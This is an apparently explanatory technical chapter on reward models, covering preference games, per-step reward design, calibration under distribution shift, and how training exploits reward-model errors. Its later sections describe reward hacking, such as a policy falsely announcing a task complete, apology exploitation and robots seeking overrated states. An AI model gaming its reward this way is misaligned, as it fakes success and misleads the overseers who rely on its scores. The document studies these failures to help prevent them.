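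Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, take the identity and build a training method on it. They train a preference model that reads two answers together and reports P(y over y′), with no separate score for either. Training then looks for

max_π min_π′ P(π over π′)

where P(π over π′) is how often an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′. The best policy is the one that does best against its toughest opponent. If both sides use it, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The KL penalty ensures that the game has only one equilibrium, a result that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) builds on. IPO turns out to be closely related. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that IPO finds such an equilibrium through self-play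 when it trains on new comparisons between the policy's own answers.

Because the method needs no scores, it can use combinations such as 0.7, 0.7 and 0.95 as they are. It can also handle cycles. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

- The first person prefers C to A and A to B.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers A to B and B to C.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another by two votes to one. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on each pair. Without a penalty, the Nash equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that strategy more than half the time.

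Maximising scores and maximising wins can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy can either always give the middle answer, or give the worst answer two-thirds of the time and the best one a third of the time. The second option has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69. But the first wins 50.5% of comparisons between the two, because the middle answer beats the worst one 67% of the time and the best one 18% of the time.

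Which policy is better depends on what the scores mean, and the preference data are the same under either interpretation. If the scores are true differences in utility, the risky policy is better, and counting wins ignores part of the benefit of the best answer. If the scores only summarise how often answers win, there is no reason to average them, and the cautious policy is better for a developer whose aim is to win.

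### Rewards for each step

When a task takes many steps, a developer may want to pay the policy as it goes. Let p_0 be the probability of success at the start and p_t the probability after step t. Paying the change at every step gives a total of

(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_T − p_(T−1)) = p_T − p_0

If the reward at each step is the change in probability, the rewards form a telescoping sum. The intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. The policy gets earlier feedback, but it can't raise the total by taking a longer route. If the reward at each step is instead p_t itself, the total grows with the time spent at a high probability.

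Suppose an agent starts at 0.3 and can reach 0.6, 0.9 and then 1 in three steps, at which point the task ends. It could also wait at 0.9 for seven more steps before finishing.

| Payment at each step | Finishing directly | Waiting first |
|---|---|---|
| Change in p | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Level of p | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Level of ln p | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Using the level of p as the reward at each step encourages the agent to linger just short of success. Using the level of ln p has the opposite effect because ln p is never positive, so each extra step before success lowers the total reward. This encourages speed, but it could also encourage the agent to fail a difficult task early if failure stops the penalties. Using the level as the reward is harmless when every attempt lasts a fixed time and the aim is to stay in a successful state, such as holding an object steady.

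Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's agent edits a record until a classifier changes its decision. Its dense reward was close to rewarding the level of the probability, because it measured the rise since the start rather than since the last step. The agent received 5 for reaching the goal. If the probability began at 0.1 and the agent raised it to 0.45, just under the threshold of 0.5, the reward for that step would be ten times the rise, or 3.5, before the penalty for straying from the original record. The agent would receive about the same reward for a second edit that kept the probability at 0.45, and could still receive the 5 afterwards.

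On a dataset of credit applications, the average number of edits rose from 1.77 with the sparse reward to 8.16 with this one, a larger increase than on the income data. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi treat longer sequences as a drawback. They measured variety separately and note that keeping edits few can conflict with keeping them varied. Some of the extra edits may also come from the agent lingering to collect more reward, though they did not test for this. A rule against editing the same feature twice limited how long the agent could linger, and on one of the other datasets the number of edits rose only from 1.46 to 1.71. Rewarding the difference between successive probabilities would have given the agent feedback at every step without the incentive to linger.

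When the probabilities are calibrated for the current policy, their successive differences average zero, because a calibrated forecast already includes any predictable change. A step therefore earns a positive reward on average only if it is better than what the policy usually does from that point.

Telescoping works equally well for ln p and the logit, because the successive differences in each add up to its total change. Telescoping determines when the policy receives its reward, but the developer still has to choose which function of the probability to base the reward on.

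### What is at stake

No function of the probability can make up for missing information about value. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident that one edit corrects a spelling mistake and 80% confident that another corrects a dangerous medical error, and that an edit does nothing if it fails. Using Whitfill and Slocum's utilities of 0.2 for a minor improvement and 100 for the medical one, the expected gains are

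0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 and 0.80 × 100 = 80

The medical edit is worth about 400 times as much as the spelling edit, but p, ln p, the logit and every other increasing function of the probability give the spelling edit the higher reward.

The correct reward is v × p, where p is the probability of success and v is its value. A developer has to get v from somewhere other than the classifier's confidence. Taking the logarithm of this reward removes the effect of v. Since ln(v × p) = ln v + ln p, the same constant, ln v, is added to the reward for every answer to a given prompt, which has no effect on the policy. A reward of v × ln p would keep v as a multiplier, but it would not be expected utility.

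## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A reward of v × p depends on p being accurate, and a classifier can be calibrated on one set of inputs but not on another. The earlier reward model had a confidence of 0.8 on both poems and programs, but people agreed with it on 70% of the poems and 90% of the programs, so it is calibrated only if users ask for equal numbers of each. If they start asking only for poems, its confidence will be ten percentage points too high, even though neither the model nor people's tastes have changed.

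### New inputs and new standards

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. In the simplest kind, covariate shift, the inputs change but people would still give each input the same label. For example, a reward model trained on English answers might be used to score Tamil ones. Advice to take a dangerous dose is equally dangerous in either language, but the model's training data contains few examples of how Tamil speakers write about doses.

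The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists updated safety criteria among the causes of shift. Suppose raters used to prefer an answer that explained how to pick a lock, and new guidelines tell them to prefer a refusal. The same pair of answers now gets the opposite label, so a confidence of 0.95 in the explanation is badly wrong. Only new labels can reveal this change, because the inputs look the same as before.

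*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes an easily missed case in which the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the answers. If a judge overrates long answers and the new model writes longer ones, the answers that score 0.8 will be worse than those that scored 0.8 before. The old conversion from scores to probabilities then no longer works, even though nobody's standards have changed.

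### Why confidence can rise far from the data

A classifier's confidence can rise on inputs unlike its training data, although ideally it would fall towards 0.5. Suppose a classifier has learned from examples with x between 0 and 1, and its logit is 2x − 1. At x = 1 the logit is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At x = 10 the logit is 19 and the confidence is 0.999999994, because the formula extends a trend from the training data to inputs far outside it.

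Neural networks can do the same. A common building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z). A network of ReLUs computes a function made up of a finite number of straight pieces, as in this example with a single input:

logit = 3 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1) − 1

At x = 1 the logit is 2, so the network gives the positive label a probability of 0.88. Beyond that point the logit falls in a straight line, by 1 for each unit of x. At x = 10 it is −7, and the network's confidence in the negative label is 0.999. To the left of zero the line happens to be flat, so the logit stays at −1 and the confidence in the negative label stays at 0.73 however far x goes.

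A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions. In region l, its logits are V_l x + a_l, where the matrix V_l has one row for each label. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if no V_l has two identical rows, then for almost any input x, the network's confidence in some label at the input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

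This happens because a ray from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each logit changes linearly with distance. The label whose logit rises fastest therefore gets an ever larger lead. Two logits would rise at the same rate if their rows were identical, as in the flat stretch of the example, but Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the lead still grows without limit after division by T. A radial basis function network does help, because each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so confidence far away falls to 1/K for K labels.

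The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness and text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so the theorem does not directly cover image classifiers or reward models for chatbots. It applies more closely to a robot's success classifier that takes unbounded measurements, such as distances, as input. For other classifiers, it mainly shows that ordinary training does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and experiments are needed to find out what happens under realistic shifts.

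### What a decade of image classifiers showed

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on versions distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five intensities each. They also trained a classifier to predict clicks on advertisements and then replaced some of the categories in its input with random ones. In both cases the correct labels stayed the same. Other tests used inputs with no correct label, such as newsgroup posts on topics the classifier had never seen.

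They compared temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the ECE for the median distorted dataset and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted datasets exceeded.

| Data | ECE | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
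| | Upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| | Upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisement clicks | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| | Upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling still improved on the plain network for images, but much less under severe distortion, and it made the click predictor worse. It applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas an ensemble can become less confident on a particular input when its networks disagree. If three networks give probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.03 for a strange image, their average is 0.54, although two of them are nearly certain. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. But the ensemble's ECE on clicks was no better than a single network's, so disagreement between networks does not reliably reveal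 every kind of shift.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image models. They found that as images became less like the training data, calibration deteriorated more slowly in newer architectures than in older ones. Larger models were better calibrated on these shifted images, and the architectures that were best calibrated on ordinary images tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones too.

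In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that still newer models were underconfident on ordinary images. Confidence usually rises relative to accuracy when images differ from the training data, and in these models the rise partly offset the underconfidence. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Recalibrating the newer models on ordinary images removed their underconfidence, and with it this offset. For one of them, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 3.4 points on the most severely corrupted images. Recalibration that improves a classifier's confidence estimates on familiar data can therefore worsen them on unfamiliar data, where the developer has no labels to check them.

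### Reward models on unfamiliar text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first such tests on a reward model. The model judged which of two summaries of an English text people had preferred. The researchers machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and averaged the results across them.

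| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they made a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell to about the level of accuracy, and the model was better calibrated on near-gibberish than on clean text.

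The ReLU theorem might suggest the opposite. A likely reason for the result is that a reward model's confidence depends on the gap between two scores, and two scrambled summaries may get similar scores. But good calibration isn't very useful if the model can no longer tell the two summaries apart. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the original human preferences may not apply to scrambled text. They tested one model on one dataset, and the model's ECE was already high on familiar English, so the exact figures are poor guides to current models.

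Inputs further from the training data are not always harder for a reward model. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 shifts and found that they coped remarkably well with extreme ones but badly with some designed to expose particular weaknesses, such as an offer of $100 for a wrong answer. Even the better training techniques performed close to chance or below it on 6 of 15 such shifts. A reward model's confidence in its favoured answer is never below 0.5, so a model that is right less than half the time must be overconfident. One cause of the poor performance was that the models tended to prefer text resembling what is common on the internet, which gives correct results on many datasets and wrong ones on others.

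### The same question in fourteen languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of language models in more than 100 languages. LLaMA3's average ECE was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages.

More recent models have a smaller version of the same problem. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability to each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. They used the same items in every language, so differences in difficulty between test sets could not explain the results. For each model, they found the confidence threshold above which it was 95% accurate in English, then applied that threshold unchanged to the other languages.

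| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell along with accuracy, but only about half as far. In Tamil, the threshold let through twice as many errors as in English. Overconfidence grew most on safety questions in Swahili, by 11.6 points. The loss of accuracy in Tamil depended heavily on the underlying language model. All eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

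A developer who uses a language model to translate an English test set could easily underestimate these losses. Du and colleagues compared such translations with human translations of the same items, and the decision models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons.

Confidence would be a poor measure of preference strength even if it fell exactly as far as accuracy. Suppose a reward model identifies the corrected medical answer 99% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Tamil, and is calibrated in both languages. The score gap is 4.6 in English and 1.4 in Tamil. The error is equally dangerous in both languages, but the policy receives less than a third as much extra reward for correcting it in Tamil.

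### New subjects, prompts and models

Some shifts from the training data do little harm. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that scores a robot's progress from camera images and a written goal. Rewording the goals reduced its accuracy at ranking pairs of states by only 0.002, partly because its training had included many wordings. New tasks were harder, such as closing a drawer when the training data only showed the robot opening one.

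Prompt wording can matter much more when it changes how a model answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold to keep a language model's error rate below 10%. The error rate was 7.8% with a more formal prompt, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for reasoning.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether calibration carries over to new subjects. Their company, FuturixAI, had built a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, using a trained output layer added to a language model. They fitted the two parameters of Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, then used the same parameters on other subjects. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary judge that used the underlying language model's next-word probabilities.

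| Subject | FuturixAI judge, ECE before → after | Ordinary judge, ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 9.6% → 7.4% | 9.4% → 11.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 8.6% → 7.5% | 19.9% → 30.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 11.8% → 8.8% | 10.0% → 11.0% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 16.2% → 14.2% | 21.1% → 23.3% |

The mathematics calibration helped one judge slightly on every new subject and harmed the other on all of them. Both judges used the same underlying language model, so a developer can't assume that a correction will work on new subjects just because it did for a similar classifier.

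The FuturixAI judge was calibrated on answers from four language models and then also scored answers from a fifth. On a broad set of mathematics problems, its ECE was 7.4% and it was slightly underconfident. On problems that the fifth model mostly failed, it was overconfident, with an average confidence of 28% when 17% of the answers were correct. The fifth model was being trained on the judge's scores at the time, which can itself distort calibration. The difference in success rates between the calibration answers and the new ones probably contributed to both errors. About 36% of the calibration answers were correct, so the judge's probabilities would tend to be too low where a model usually succeeds and too high where it usually fails.

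### Putting bounds on a reward

A reward model can also report how uncertain it is about its own scores. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of doing this:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, all reading the output of one fixed language model.
- An ensemble of eight versions of a language model, each with its own small set of trained adjustments.
- A single model trained with DPO that scores each answer 20 times, with different parts of its final layer switched off at random.
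- A Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible weights for the final layer.

Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, such as the standard deviation across the ensemble. The bounds are r plus or minus a chosen multiple of u. Suppose answer A's score is between 1.5 and 2.5 and answer B's is between 0.5 and 1.5. The score gap is then between 0 and 2, so the probability that people prefer A is between 0.50 and 0.88, with a central estimate of 0.73.

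*RewardUQ* tests such bounds by sorting comparisons into bins by their lower bound and checking whether people chose the answer at least as often as the bin's average lower bound. If that average is 0.70 and the observed frequency is 0.66, the error is 0.04. If the frequency is 0.85, the error is zero. Upper bounds need no separate test for pairs, because an upper bound on the probability that A beats B also gives a lower bound on the probability that B beats A.

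Useless bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass this test, so *RewardUQ* also ranks the methods on a score that rises when a model is confidently right and falls when it is confidently wrong. A model counts as confident when its ranges for the two answers do not overlap. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on 26 million preference comparisons. The error in the bounds was typically below 4%, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

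*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a Bayesian method for simulated robots that needs less computation. It tracks uncertainty along only a few directions in the network's weights and updates that estimate after each comparison. Its calibration was at least as good as that of the four other methods tested.

*RewardUQ* trained on three preference datasets and tested on another, so its results include some shift. But it did not increase the shift step by step, as Ovadia and colleagues did, so its results don't show whether the bounds widen enough as inputs become less like the training data. These methods also can't be expected to detect some shifts. If a language model's features barely change when a digit in a drug dose changes, all 20 networks that use those features may give the same wrong answer. And if raters' standards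 have changed since the training data was collected, every member of an ensemble will have learned the old standards.

### What each correction needs

The most direct correction is to recalibrate with labels from the new population, which often takes few labels. Du and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each language using 500 labelled items, which reduced the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature instead left the models 2.1 points underconfident. Recalibrating the FuturixAI judge with 100 labelled programming answers reduced its ECE on programming from 14.2% to 9.0%.

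To recalibrate, the developer must first know that the inputs have shifted, then find people who can judge the new ones, such as people who know both Tamil and medicine for Tamil medical answers. Recalibration also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 89% of the time in English but only 85% in Tamil, and changing the temperature doesn't change how the answers rank. To reach 95% accuracy, the models had to leave 40% of the items unanswered in Tamil, compared with 15% in English.

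Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, reduce the labelling needed by searching a large pool of prompts for cases where two reward models disagree most. This finds mistakes efficiently, and it uncovered systematic failures. But those cases are deliberately unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right on ordinary prompts.

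If only the overall frequency of the label has changed, a developer can correct a success classifier without labelling individual outputs, as with the heart classifier and its enriched training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the general formula:

new logit = old logit + ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the old frequency and q is the new one. A fall from 36% correct to 17%, as with the hard mathematics problems, lowers every logit by 1.0 and turns a confidence of 0.50 into 0.27. The developer needs to know the new frequency and must assume that correct answers still look like earlier correct answers, and wrong ones like earlier wrong ones. This assumption would fail if harder problems produced more convincing mistakes. The adjustment has no effect on reward models that compare pairs, because the frequency is always 50% when each pair counts in both orders.

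Importance weighting corrects for a change in the mixture of inputs. It gives each old labelled example a weight equal to its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. If users who asked for poems and programs equally often now ask for poems 90% of the time, each poem gets a weight of 1.8 and each program 0.2. The reward model's old average of 0.8, from 0.7 on poems and 0.9 on programs, then becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72, the correct average for the new mixture.

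The weights are much harder to obtain for whole answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this approach to retrain reward models, but it needs the probability that the original language model assigned to every answer in the training data. A developer who collected answers from several outside models usually doesn't have those probabilities. Weighting also can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the old data, such as Tamil text when none of the labelled examples are in Tamil.

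Automatic detection needs no labels, but it only flags unfamiliar inputs. LeVine and colleagues tried a detector based on the total size of a reward model's two scores. Given one English pair and one with translated summaries, it would pick out the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result may be weak partly because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so their overall level can vary arbitrarily between prompts.

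*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a check for each new model whose answers a judge will score. The developer collects some human labels for that model's answers and tests whether the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate or stop making absolute claims about the answers' quality. The test can miss errors that cancel out in the average.

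## How policy optimisation exploits overconfidence

A calibration test compares confidence with labels on a fixed set of inputs. During reinforcement learning the inputs keep changing, because the policy produces them and each round of training makes high-scoring outputs more common. An output can score highly because it is good or because the classifier overrates it, and training reinforces it either way.

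### Selecting the errors

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If a system generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average the chosen output's true quality is about 1.8 above the mean, and error accounts for the other half of its lead.

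Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If X is quality, Z is an independent error that averages zero, and both are normal, then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error's standard deviation were half that of quality, the top output of 100 would score 2.8 above the mean, and 2.2 of that would come from quality.

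A developer who knew the two variances could correct the forecast by halving every output's lead over the average. The scores would then match expected quality, even for the highest-scoring output. But the system would still choose the same output.

In this simple case, selecting from more outputs never lowers quality. Choosing from 10,000 outputs raises the winning score's lead to 5.4 and the true gain to 2.7. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, for example if a rare kind of output is both poor and greatly overrated.

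*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The starting model gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2%. The answers' true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which gives the third answer the highest reward. The table below uses a spurious score of 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, and the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty of weight β.

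| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so mild training helps. Stronger training over-optimises the reward. The policy learns to give the overrated answer, and acceptability drops below its starting level while the reward keeps rising.

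### Why average calibration is not enough

Suppose a success classifier is perfectly calibrated on the starting policy's outputs. Of 10,000 outputs that score 0.99, 9,900 are good and 100 are bad, so one picked at random has a 1% chance of being bad.

Training the policy can change that percentage without changing the classifier. Suppose the 100 bad outputs all use the same trick, such as confidently announcing that the task is complete, and this trick would score 0.99 on any prompt. The starting policy, which mostly attempts the task, scores 0.99 on 60% of prompts and 0.30 on the rest, an average of 0.71. A policy that always uses the trick averages 0.99. Training therefore moves the policy towards the trick until every output is bad but scores 0.99.

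Calibration is an average over all outputs with the same score. To be safe in training, a classifier would have to be calibrated separately on every kind of output that training could make common. Held-out data can't establish this for rare outputs. If the starting policy uses a trick once in 100,000 answers, a test set of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A training run that samples a million answers would produce it about ten times, even if training didn't make it more frequent.

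*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy trained on it exploited the pattern.

### When the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is the usual defence, because it penalises the policy for making rare outputs common. Raising the probability of a kind of output from *q* to a larger value *a* adds a penalty of roughly *a* ln(*a*/*q*). The defence works only if this penalty exceeds the reward that the policy gains from the error.

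*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. The table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x). In each row, the policy produces errors above a given size just often enough to add at least about 10 to its average reward.

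| Size of error | How often the policy produces it | KL cost if heavy-tailed | KL cost if light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can get the same extra reward with less and less KL divergence by producing larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from error and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is almost no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Other policies also earn very high rewards, so whether training finds these ones depends on the details of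 the training method.

If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. Light tails alone don't guarantee this. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to ordinary outputs with large errors, so expected quality cannot rise more than one standard deviation above average, however strict the selection becomes.

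To find out which kind of error is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also scored 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with the larger model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. A stronger search might find worse cases, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the error is independent of quality. Since over-optimisation happens in practice, they suspect that the error is not independent of quality.

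### Robots that fool their classifiers

A robot's success classifier typically learns from a limited set of images of success and failure. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that during training the robot can reach states unlike those images, and the classifier can wrongly score some of these states as successes. The robot then learns to return to them. Complete protection would require examples of failure covering every state the robot could reach.

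The researchers therefore had the robot ask a person for labels as it learned. At regular intervals, it showed the person the state that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the person said whether it was one. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common way to choose what to label, worked less well. The robot is misled by states that the classifier overrates, and these have high scores.

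*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs no such labels and which *MURAL* later improved on. VICE treats the states the robot visits as failures, so if the robot starts to exploit an overrated state, that state soon makes up many of the negative examples and its score falls. In one simulation, a four-legged robot started three metres from its goal. It ended an average of 2.71 metres away with a fixed classifier, trained on successes and on states from random movement, and 0.64 metres away with VICE.

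Singh and colleagues compared the methods on a real robot arm, using 80 images of success for each task and 25 to 75 questions. Each figure is a success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

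The combination learned every task within about four hours. The success rates alone don't prove that the fixed classifier failed because the robot exploited it, since a classifier with a sharp boundary can also fail by giving the robot too little guidance.

*SERL*, the robot-training package from Luo and colleagues, offers VICE as an option for the same reason. But in its own tests, cable routing and moving an object between bins used ordinary binary classifiers, and a third task used the true outcome. The trained robots succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. So policies don't always exploit a fixed classifier, at least in a short training run. The 20 human demonstrations at the start of each run may also have kept the robot close to genuine successes.

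#### When real successes count as failures

VICE has the opposite problem once the robot becomes competent, because some of the states it labels as failures are successes. Suppose half of an ordinary classifier's training examples are the user's successes and half are the robot's states. If a share s of the robot's states are successes that look just like the user's, the calibrated confidence for a successful state is

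0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

The classifier's confidence in the success state is 0.99 when the robot succeeds 1% of the time, 0.67 when it succeeds half the time and 0.50 when it always succeeds. The state is equally good in all three cases, but its reward falls because the robot reaches it more often.

Fu and colleagues' original version of VICE partly corrects for this. Its classifier has the form

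D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

where s is now a state, a is an action, p is the learned estimate used for the reward, and π is the policy's probability of taking that action. When the policy takes an action more often, the second term in the denominator grows, so D can fall without any fall in p. This holds exactly only when training has converged.

The problem can be serious in a closely related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to tell a policy's behaviour from an expert's. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues studied it in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), using a simulated grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". As the agent improves, the classifier can tell it from the expert only by irrelevant quirks in the expert's demonstrations, and successful episodes may eventually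 score as low as failures. The ordinary method failed on all four tasks. When the researchers used the true outcomes to remove successful episodes from the negative examples, the agent needed at most a tenth as many samples.

That test needed the true reward, which a developer normally lacks. A practical alternative pairs an episode with the wrong instruction, so that walking to a yellow key becomes an example of failing to pick up a box. Such examples are almost certainly failures, but the classifier is no longer trained on the agent's behaviour paired with its actual instructions, and the agent may exploit the classifier's resulting mistakes. A second classifier is meant to discourage this.

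*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) instead treats the agent's episodes as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If the share of successes were known, the training loss could be corrected for them. But that share changes as the agent learns, and estimating it is a large part of the original problem.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because researchers need fresh judgments at many points in training. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

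At first both scores rose, and then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score closely followed

- d(a − bd) when the system picked the best of n answers
- d(a − b ln d) after reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data helped too, but going through the same data four times did not.

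The proxies' probabilities were miscalibrated, because the labels recorded only which answer the gold model scored higher, not by how much. The researchers corrected this after the experiments by rescaling the logits. Rescaling never changes which answer best-of-n picks, and best-of-n over-optimised too, so the damage came from the proxies overrating particular answers relative to others. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

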